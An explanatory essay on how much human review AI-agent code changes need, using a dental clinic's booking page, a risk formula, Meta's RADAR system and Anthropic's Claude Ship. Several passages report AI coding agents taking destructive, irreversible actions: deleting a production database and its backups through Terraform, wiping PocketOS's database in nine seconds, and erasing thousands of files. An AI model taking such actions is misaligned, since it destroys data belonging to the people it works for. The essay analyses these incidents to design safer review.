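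Someone therefore has to look at each difference and decide whether it is intended, and *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (2026) describes this as standard practice. Many differences are trivial, such as a shift of less than a pixel. Setting the tool to ignore small differences helps, but it can also hide a real fault, such as a wrong digit in the clinic's phone number. A reviewer who has seen fifty harmless alarms may approve a real fault without looking, and the fault then becomes part of the new reference. Vitest's *Visual Regression Testing*, the manual for another testing tool, tells developers to review updated images before saving them. If an agent can replace the images without this review, it can approve its own mistakes.

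AI can do some of the sorting. *RippleGUItester* (2026) presents a system that compares screens before and after a change and classifies each difference as expected or as a bug, depending on whether it fits the purpose of the change. This should work well for a request like "make the time slots larger", but probably less well for "make the page friendlier", which could justify almost any difference.

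### From a favourite colour to a named value

The owner may also approve something that applies to every page, such as a cream background. The agent can save the colour's code, say #FBF3E4, under the name "page background", and the clinic's blue under "button". Every page then refers to colours by these names, and a program can reject any colour that hasn't been saved. If the owner later prefers a different cream, the agent changes it in one place.

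A list of approved colours can't ensure that they work together. The grey text #767676 passed the contrast requirement on white, with a ratio of 4.54. The cream has a luminance of about 0.902, so on the new background the ratio is

> (0.902 + 0.05) / (0.181 + 0.05) ≈ 4.12

which is below the minimum of 4.5. The owner chose cream to make the page calmer, and in doing so made the text fail a different requirement. The contrast test therefore has to run again whenever someone changes a named colour.

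### Dividing up the clinic's requirements

No experiment has tested how best to divide an interface's requirements between criteria and previews. The evidence suggests starting with a short list of rules that must always hold, using previews to find out what people can only recognise, and then saving as much as possible of what they learn as checks. For the clinic, the division could look like this:

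| Requirement | Method | Reason | What to keep for later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients cannot take the same slot | Criteria | The rule covers every slot, and one person with one phone can't make two bookings at the same instant | A database constraint for each dentist and slot, and a test with simultaneous requests |
| Text has enough contrast to read | Criteria | A program can calculate the ratio for every piece of text | The contrast test, repeated after every change of colour |
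| A first-time patient can book without help | Both | The clinic can set the pass mark in advance, but has to watch newcomers to learn where they get stuck | The pass mark, and a test for each obstacle the clinic has removed |
| The page feels calm and trustworthy | Preview | The people whose reaction counts have to see the page, and no list of features can replace them | A reference image and named colours, which show when the page needs a fresh look |
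| Cancelling deletes the record and e-mails the patient | Criteria | The page can display a confirmation even if neither has happened | One test that looks for the record in the database, and another that checks a test mailbox |

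## Risk, reversibility and the amount of review

Once the clinic's booking page is live, the owner needs a way to decide how much checking each change deserves. The agent may submit thirty changes a week, from a new button colour to a cancellation feature. Spending half an hour on each would take someone at the clinic fifteen hours, mostly on changes that could hardly hurt anyone, but skipping all checks would let the cancellation feature go live unchecked.

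How much review a change needs depends on its risk, which combines the chance that the change is wrong with the harm it would do if it were. The harm depends partly on the change's reach, the number of people or records it can affect before someone stops it. Engineers often call this the blast radius. Time to notice is the time from release until somebody realises that something is wrong. Reversibility is how completely, quickly and easily people can undo a change's effects as well as its code.

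A misspelt heading reaches every visitor, but someone will soon mention it and the agent can fix it in a minute. A cancel button that deletes the wrong patient's appointment may affect only one person a day, but the clinic may not find out until that patient arrives.

### One-way and two-way doors

In his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2015, which Retail Week reprinted, the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, compared decisions to doors. Someone who dislikes what is behind a one-way door can't go back, so Bezos wanted people to make such decisions slowly and after wide consultation. Most decisions are two-way doors, and one person with good judgement, or a small group, can make them quickly. He worried that large companies use the slow process for both kinds and stop experimenting as a result.

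In the next year's letter, on Amazon's website, Bezos added that being wrong may cost less than people think if they are good at correcting course, whereas being slow is sure to be expensive. He was writing about business in general, but the argument suits work with agents. If an agent can change a button back in a minute, a half-hour meeting about it would probably take more time than fixing the mistake.

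Bezos reserved the slow process for decisions that are both consequential and irreversible. Sending an e-mail with a typo is irreversible, but it's too minor to need a committee. Bezos's successor, Andy Jassy, defined a two-way door more strictly in Amazon's letter for 2024, as a decision that people can reverse with "few (if any) ramifications". The faulty cancel button doesn't meet this definition, because restoring the old code doesn't bring back the records.

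### A rule for when to review

Reversibility comes in degrees, and a formula can take account of them better than two kinds of door can. The clinic should review a change before release if

> q × p × (r × T + D) > c

The chance that the change is wrong is p. A faulty change does harm at a rate of r dollars an hour for T hours, the time it takes to notice the fault and undo it. D is the damage that remains after the change is undone. The expected loss is p times the total harm, rT + D. Review catches only a share q of faults, so the left-hand side is the loss that review can be expected to prevent. The cost of the review, c, includes the reviewer's time and any delay. Reach has no letter of its own because it raises both r and D.

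Factories have used a similar rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming compared the share of defective parts in a delivery with the cost of inspecting one part, divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. If the share is higher than that ratio, the factory should inspect every part, and if it is lower, none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls this the all-or-none rule. Solving the clinic's inequality for p gives the same comparison, with an allowance for reviewers who miss things:

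> p > c / (q × (r × T + D))

The figures below are invented, and a review costs $15.

| Change | q | p | r | T | D | Loss that review prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New button colour | 0.5 | 0.1 | $5 | 2 hours | $0 | $0.50 |
| Cancellation feature | 0.5 | 0.02 | $50 | 10 hours | $100,000 | $1,005 |
| Cancellation feature, with deleted records recoverable | 0.5 | 0.02 | $50 | 10 hours | about $0 | $5 |

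The colour is five times as likely to be wrong as the cancellation feature, but it isn't worth reviewing beforehand. Nearly all of the $1,005 comes from D, the cost of lost records, missed treatment and perhaps a lawsuit. The owner doesn't need a precise figure for D, because even if it were only $10,000, review would still be worth seven times its cost.

The formula probably understates the value of review when D is large. It treats a 2% chance of losing $100,000 as the same as a certain loss of $2,000, but an owner whose practice would not survive the larger loss should pay more than $2,000 to avoid the risk. Much of the harm also falls on patients, so she will set D too low if she counts only her own losses.

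If the clinic can recover deleted records, the value of review falls to $5, and the owner could reasonably skip it. This assumes recovery always works. If it fails one time in a hundred, the expected D is $1,000 and review is worth $15, which equals its cost.

### A backup that disappeared with the database

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, thought he had working backups when an agent deleted two and a half years of students' work on the night of 26 February 2026. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

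Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and databases according to a written description. Terraform keeps a record of what it has built, and Grigorev had left that record on his old computer. Without it, Terraform started to build everything again. He noticed that the list of new items was far too long, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.

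Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current record with an old one that listed the live course platform. The agent then proposed to delete the duplicates through Terraform because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and didn't stop it. The command deleted the live database, the servers, the network and the automatic backups.

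He found out soon afterwards, when he saw that the platform was down, but getting the data back took 24 hours, so T was about a day. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows, and he had already begun to plan for a permanent loss. D turned out to be small only because Amazon's support staff found a copy that he hadn't known about and couldn't see in his own account.

Grigorev's account is more credible than most stories about agents that delete things because he writes first-hand, gives times and commands, and blames himself. It also shows how much q depends on what a person looks at. He reviewed the step by reading the agent's explanation and agreeing with it. The explanation would have been sound if the record had listed only the duplicates. He needed to see the list of what Terraform was about to delete, but the command ran with automatic approval, which removes the pause for checking that list.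 He could probably have spotted the course database there in a minute.

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He also added backups outside Terraform's control and a lock that someone has to remove before deleting the database. Every night, an automatic job builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that it answers a query. The nightly job may be the most useful of these measures for anyone who relies on recovery instead of review, because it regularly tests whether D is small.

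### What recovery covers

Similar mistakes can do very different amounts of damage, because a change can be reverted only while the earlier version exists somewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, a law professor asked Claude to correct page numbers and lost a year of lecture notes, but recovered them from Dropbox. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a since-deleted Reddit post about an agent that wiped some 48,000 working files, along with the stored history that could have restored them, and the developer had no copy elsewhere.

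A second copy with the same provider may not be enough. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that when Google Cloud deleted an Australian investment fund's systems in 2024, copies in other regions did not save the data, but a backup with another company did.

The undo function also has to cover the route the agent takes. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss, but the hosting company, Railway, says it has since recovered everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf that people who deleted data through its website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The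 agent had sent its request directly to Railway's system, where deletion was immediate. Railway then extended the 48-hour period to such requests.

Even that would not protect the clinic from a faulty cancel button. Another Railway customer, who had lost data through a command inside a database, asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply in the support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that the two cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole storage volume. The cancel button removes a single record inside the database, so the clinic needs its own way to undo the deletion. The agent could mark the appointment as cancelled, hide it from the calendar and erase it thirty days later. The clinic would then have to amend its requirement that cancelling deletes the record, and tell patients how long it keeps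 their details.

Thirty days is only useful if somebody notices the mistake in time. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to the *Backups* page of its manual. A patient who books her next check-up six months ahead may not discover that it has vanished until she arrives, and by then every copy of the record could be gone. A long time to notice therefore raises D as well as T. The cancellation e-mail can shorten that time if the software takes the address from the record it deletes, because a patient who wrongly loses her appointment will then hear within minutes.

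### Previews, staged releases and switches

A fault that someone finds in a preview does almost no harm, because no patient has used that version. This is true only if the preview has its own data. If it shares the live database, then when the receptionist tries out a cancellation, it removes a real appointment. Faults that aren't visible in the preview also carry over to the live version.

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) suggests staged release for high-risk changes, along with independent tests and review by the people responsible for the code. If a tenth of patients get the new cancellation feature, r falls from $50 an hour to $5 during the trial. D falls in proportion if each faulty cancellation damages one record, but not if a single click can erase the whole table.

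Staged release suits large companies better than small clinics. Suppose a clinic takes 20 bookings a day, two of them through the new version, and a fault in that version affects one booking in 50. After ten days the new version has handled only 20 bookings, and the chance that the fault has occurred even once is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The clinic would do better to release the new version to everyone on a quiet morning and watch closely.

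A feature switch is a setting that turns part of the software off without a new release. It shortens the time to undo a fault, but not the time to notice it. If T is ten hours and the clinic takes nine and a half hours to notice the fault, a switch can save at most half an hour. An alarm that goes off when cancellations exceed the usual number could save much more. Neither restores anything the feature has already deleted.

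### Cases that strain the rule

Suppose a faulty change makes the reminder feature e-mail 2,000 patients that the clinic has cancelled their appointments. The agent can restore the old code in a minute, but it can't recall the e-mails. If each one costs the clinic $5 in phone calls and missed visits, D is $10,000. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.5, review is worth $50. The clinic could require a person's approval after the first 20 e-mails, which would cut D to $100 and the value of reviewing the code to 50 cents. Card payments are only partly reversible, because the clinic can refund a double charge but the patient's card may be declined before the refund arrives.

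A small change can also do lasting harm. The clinic charges $40 for late cancellations, and the page says "Free cancellation up to 24 hours before". The agent is asked to shorten the text and cuts it to "Free cancellation". Every test passes, and patients who believe the new text complain only when the bill arrives four weeks later. If the wording costs patients a total of $1 an hour, the harm over those 672 hours is $672. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.8, review is worth about $54, and the receptionist could do it in a minute because she knows about the fee. The formula doesn't include the number of changed lines, which would be a poor guide to risk in this case.

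The formula works less well when many small changes together make a page worse. If each of forty changes justifies only 50 cents of review, together they justify $20, so one $15 review of them all would be worth the money if it caught the same share of faults. But some of the harm comes only from the combination, as when several useful notices push the calendar off a phone's first screen, even though the expected loss from each notice is close to zero. The clinic has to apply the rule to a month's changes as a group, for instance by having the owner compare the current page with a screenshot from a month ago. Waiting much longer would make the changes harder to remove, since later ones build on earlier ones.

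The hardest figure to estimate is usually p. Companies with enough past changes can train a model to score risk, as *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes, but the clinic has no such history. It can still calculate how high p must be for review to be worthwhile. For the cancellation feature without recovery, the threshold is 15 / (0.5 × 100,500), or about one in 3,350. The owner can be fairly sure that an agent gets a new feature like this wrong more often than that. For the button colour, the threshold is 300%, so she can skip the review whatever p is.

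The estimate matters only for the cases in between. When records are recoverable, the threshold is 6%. Manufacturers facing similar uncertainty inspect everything from a new supplier until the quality is good enough, and accept shipments from trusted suppliers without inspection (Baudin, 2017). If p were 6% and review caught half the faults, each review would have a 3% chance of finding one, and the chance of a hundred reviews finding nothing would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. After a hundred clean reviews, the owner could reasonably stop, provided those hundred changes resemble the next one. The owner should treat a new model like a new supplier. No realistic number of clean reviews could show that p is below one in 3,350, because that would take about 20,000.

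### How much review, and what kind

The expected loss in the formula, p × (r × T + D), limits how much the clinic should spend on review. The kind of requirement determines which form of review has a high q. If the cancel button deletes the wrong record, q is close to zero for a look at the preview and high for a test that checks the database. For the requirement that the page look calm, q is high for a look at the preview and close to zero for the database test. A trial with newcomers has the highest q for obstacles to booking, and reading the code has the highest q for missing access checks that nobody has thought to test.

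High risk therefore doesn't always call for more tests or code review. If the clinic is about to pay for a large advertising campaign that sends people to a redesigned page, it may be worth asking fifty patients how the page feels. The button colour also depends on taste, but the owner can glance at it after release.

Repeating the same form of review can be worth less than its calculated value. The expected loss from the cancellation feature without recovery is $2,010. If each review catches half the remaining faults, the first is worth $1,005, the second about $503, and the seventh $15.70, just over its cost. But this calculation assumes that each reviewer has the same chance of catching what the others missed. Seven people who watch the same confirmation appear will all miss the same deleted record. The clinic would get more from one test, one reading of the code and one morning of real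 use than from seven reviews of the same kind.

People who read code can also focus on particular parts of a change. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) presents Spotlight, a tool that picks out the few parts of a large change that most need a person's attention. It prioritizes correctness, security and performance over style because human reviewers consistently act on those problems. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, whose suggestions included asking for evidence suited to the particular risk of a change. For the cancellation feature, that evidence could be a database record from before and after a test cancellation, which the receptionist could check without reading code.

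Requiring review for everything may reduce q for the changes that matter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in public AI research projects. Another person had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Human reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines over time. They may simply have found less to criticise, but the paper interprets the decline as a sign that they were paying less attention. If so, an owner who has to approve thirty button colours may be less likely to notice what is wrong with the cancellation feature.

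## Sorting changes by risk in practice

The clinic's owner can stop reviewing button colours because she knows they can do little harm. Meta has too many changes to sort by hand. In May 2026, it described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that picks out low-risk changes and releases many of them without a person reading the code.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* explains why Meta built the system. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. The changes that people submitted also doubled in length. Together, these increases suggest that there was about three times as much code to review per developer. Reviewers reached a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

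### How RADAR chooses

RADAR applies different rules to changes from different sources:

- A conversion program makes the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an old command with a new one. Meta vets the program once, and its changes then skip the AI review.
- An AI model can also make bulk edits, but its output varies from file to file, so RADAR checks each edit separately.
- Meta's coding agent, RACER, works from runbooks, which are saved instructions for tasks such as removing unused code. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have produced enough released changes, few reverts or rejections, and no production incidents (failures in the live software, such as an outage).
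- A person who submits a change needs a suitable job or a record of past changes, and must belong to a team that is on call to fix problems.

Each runbook has its own record. If two runbooks make identical edits and one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks only that one.

A human always reviews open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and anything that already requires an additional review. Meta also bars runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas. It bars any runbook with "test" in the name as well, so that an agent can't alter the tests unsupervised.

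RADAR then uses the Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause trouble, mainly a production incident. Meta sets thresholds as percentiles, so a threshold at the 5th percentile admits only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk. The 5th percentile is the default for changes written by people. The usual threshold is the 20th percentile for AI sources and the 50th for runbooks with a strong safety record. Groups within Meta can choose their own thresholds, and one has in effect switched the score off for automated changes. Because a percentile only ranks changes against each other, half of them will always pass a threshold at the 50th percentile if Meta keeps recalculating it from recent changes, even if changes in general become riskier.

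Next, an AI reviewer reads the code and sorts what it finds into safe and risky signals. Safe signals include removing unused code, tidying code without changing what it does, adding tests, and updating documentation or static resources. Risky signals include bugs, security holes, slower performance, and large structural changes. The reviewer can approve a change only if everything in it counts as safe and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any risky signal sends the change to a person.

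After an automated change passes, it waits for a set time before release, and a person can still reject it during this delay. That helps only if somebody looks, which seems unlikely for most changes when RADAR reviews up to 25,000 a day. Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which limits the damage it can do in a day if it suddenly goes wrong, even if nobody notices.

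For changes written by people, RADAR has two levels of approval. At the first, the author can release the change immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. At the second, which has stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

### What the results can show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the paper and released 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate.

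Both rates cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't release. The differences would still be impressive if every revert and incident came from the changes it did release. Those changes would then have 54% of the revert rate of other changes, instead of a third, and about one thirty-first of the incident rate.

The larger problem is that RADAR chooses changes because they look safe. The paper illustrates the Diff Risk Score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 1,000 out of a million changes cause incidents:

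| | Changes | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 100,000 | 600 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 900,000 | 400 | 0.44 |

The flagged changes cause incidents nearly 14 times as often as the others, even if the same people review both groups with the same care. RADAR selects changes much more strictly than this, so its low incident rate could be due entirely to which changes it selects. The rate doesn't show what would have happened if people had reviewed those same changes.

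The paper's one piece of evidence on that question is in a footnote. Experts examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded, though the wording is unclear, that a human reviewer would have detected none of them. But the experts judged with hindsight and on Meta's behalf, and reviewers also prevent problems other than incidents. The paper acknowledges that developers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and that they revert some changes only as a precaution.

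The effect of relaxing the threshold on safety is also uncertain. Meta moved it from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31%. The paper reports that safety did not decline, but it gives only one revert rate and one incident rate for all 535,290 changes, not separate rates from before and after the move.

Meta could settle much of this by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers. If one eligible change in 10,000 causes an incident when people review it, 300,000 human-reviewed changes should produce about 30 incidents. If the other 300,000 produced 60, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The experiment would need 600,000 changes, only slightly more than RADAR has already reviewed.

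RADAR could still be worthwhile even if the unreviewed half had a somewhat higher incident rate, because reviewers who no longer read routine clean-ups have more time for risky changes and may catch more faults there. The experiment on eligible changes would not measure that benefit, so Meta would have to compare whole teams with and without RADAR.

### Harm that causes no incident

A risk score trained on incidents can predict only the kinds of harm that a company records as incidents. It would likely miss an ugly or confusing screen, which doesn't cause an outage. A score like Meta's would probably rate the clinic's misleading "Free cancellation" edit as very safe, since rewording a sentence rarely causes a crash.

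The AI reviewer might not catch such problems either. Static resources, files such as images that software sends to users unchanged, count as a safe signal. Suppose the agent replaces the clinic's small logo with a tall photograph of the building, and the photograph pushes the calendar off a phone's first screen. Only an image file has changed, so the change could qualify for release without review.

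This matters less for Meta's clean-up work than it would for the clinic, because removing unused code shouldn't alter what users see. An ugly screen is also usually easy to revert, so a glance after release may be enough. The system still needs a way to ensure that someone looks, such as a visual regression test that alerts the person responsible for the page.

A large company could also train a second score on complaints, support calls and abandoned forms. With enough examples, this score might identify changes to sentences about fees as risky. It would be less useful for a page that patients find cold but use anyway, because their reaction would not appear in the data.

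### Whether authorship is a risk factor

In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reported how 239 practitioners from 31 countries treat AI-written changes when reviewing code. All had experience of code review, and 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. The researchers recruited them from open-source projects and through LinkedIn.

Respondents rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to accept each of eight kinds of change without further explanation, assuming it had passed its automated tests. They did this first for changes written by people and then for changes written by AI. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely".

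| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Routine clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should leave behaviour unchanged | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Log-in and security | 8.4% | 5.4% |

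Reviewers trusted AI-written changes less in every row, and their experience of code review made no clear difference to the gap. But the kind of change mattered much more than who wrote it. They were more willing to accept an AI-written clean-up than a human-written restructuring, and hardly any of them would accept security changes from either source without an explanation.

The gap was widest for restructuring. Passing tests show only that the tested behaviour survived, so the reviewer has to rely on the author's assurance for everything else. Reviewers may feel that a colleague who gives this assurance has thought about it, whereas an agent can produce the same sentence automatically.

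These gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship. The question about AI always came second, so respondents could see that the researchers were inviting a comparison. It was also about further human explanation, which people may want more when no human wrote the code. A better test would show reviewers the same real change with a randomly chosen authorship label.

The survey measures trust rather than faults, so it can't establish whether reviewers are too suspicious of AI or not suspicious enough. The SWE-chat study gives some reason for suspicion, since it found more security weaknesses per line in code that agents had written almost alone. An AI-written change may also come with a fluent description even if nobody understands the change, so a good description is weaker evidence of care than it used to be.

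Meta's default threshold is stricter for people (the 5th percentile) than for AI sources (the 20th). This makes sense because a runbook builds up a record by repeating one narrow task, while a person may submit a new feature one day and a security fix the next. If a runbook's last thousand clean-ups caused no trouble, that record is better evidence about its next one than the fact that an AI wrote it.

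Authorship is also hard to establish because many changes are written partly by a person and partly by an AI. If a company reviews declared AI use more strictly, its developers have a reason not to declare it. It seems better to ask everyone for the same evidence, including the name of a person who will maintain the code. Of the respondents, 41.8% already required a named person before reviewing an AI-written change. Respondents tended to consider stricter treatment fair when it responded to missing evidence or effort, not to AI authorship alone.

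Who wrote a change can still be a rough guide to its risk when a company knows nothing else about the source. This doesn't help the clinic, because the same agent writes every change. The owner would learn more from a record of how often each kind of change has gone wrong.

### How companies changed their rules in 2026

Amazon's outages in March 2026 show how hard it can be to attribute a failure to AI. For a time, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that internal documents had described a "trend of incidents" and listed changes made with generative AI among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents, first reported by CNBC, in which a senior vice president planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

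Amazon disputes much of this coverage. It says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, according to the company, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

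Amazon's denial may be accurate even if it also plans to add friction, since a company can slow down changes to its checkout whoever writes them. If Amazon is right about the cause, a rule that covered only AI-written code would not have applied to this mistake. A limit on how far any one error can spread would have helped either way.

Anthropic has gone in the other direction and now requires less human approval. When the company launched a set of reviewing agents in March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that approving a change was "still a human call". By October, the team that builds Claude Code had dropped this requirement for some changes. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of a post by the company, lists three levels of risk, which a model assigns after reading the change:

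| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features only for staff, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes and sensitive areas such as the automatic updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

A second model can flag a change for human approval even when the first has rated it low-risk. New features normally go to Anthropic's own staff first, behind a feature switch.

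The clinic shouldn't copy the low-risk level as it stands, because wording can mislead people. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes how Anthropic's documentation confused a customer by implying that an administrator's key could retrieve usage data that it couldn't. An agent wrote the correction, a documentation reviewer approved it, and the team merged it that evening, but the error had already misled the customer.

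Anthropic says the Claude Code team merged more than twice as many changes in September as in June, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The share could have fallen because agents submitted more small, safe changes. As with RADAR, there was no randomly chosen comparison group.

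The total number of failures matters because users experience every one, however many other changes succeed. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the software company went from merging about 30 changes on its busiest weekdays to about 74, and that incidents grew roughly in proportion, which suggests each change was about as risky as before. A company that reviews changes one at a time may therefore also want to limit how many incidents it will tolerate in a month.

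Anthropic began to offer automatic approval to customers in November, as part of a service called Claude Ship. A team writes a policy file that says which changes Claude may approve and which need a person. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's warning that the tool may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law can't use the service, which may rule it out for a dental clinic. But the clinic can still write a policy for its own agent:

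> The agent may release changes to colours and spacing. The receptionist approves any change to words or pictures that patients see. The owner reviews the test results and then approves any change that can delete a record, take a payment or e-mail more than 20 patients.

Anthropic advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode, in which Claude's approval isn't yet required for a merge. The clinic could do something similar for a month. People would decide on every change as before, while the agent recorded which ones it would have released. The owner could then count how many of those a person had rejected. As long as nobody saw the agent's verdict before deciding, she would have two separate verdicts on the same changes, which Meta's comparison of different changes can't provide.

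A month of such records could reveal that the agent would have released misleading wording or an oversized photograph. A month is too short to reveal a fault that occurs once in several thousand changes, so the owner should continue to require her own approval for any change that deletes records, even if she and the agent have agreed every time.
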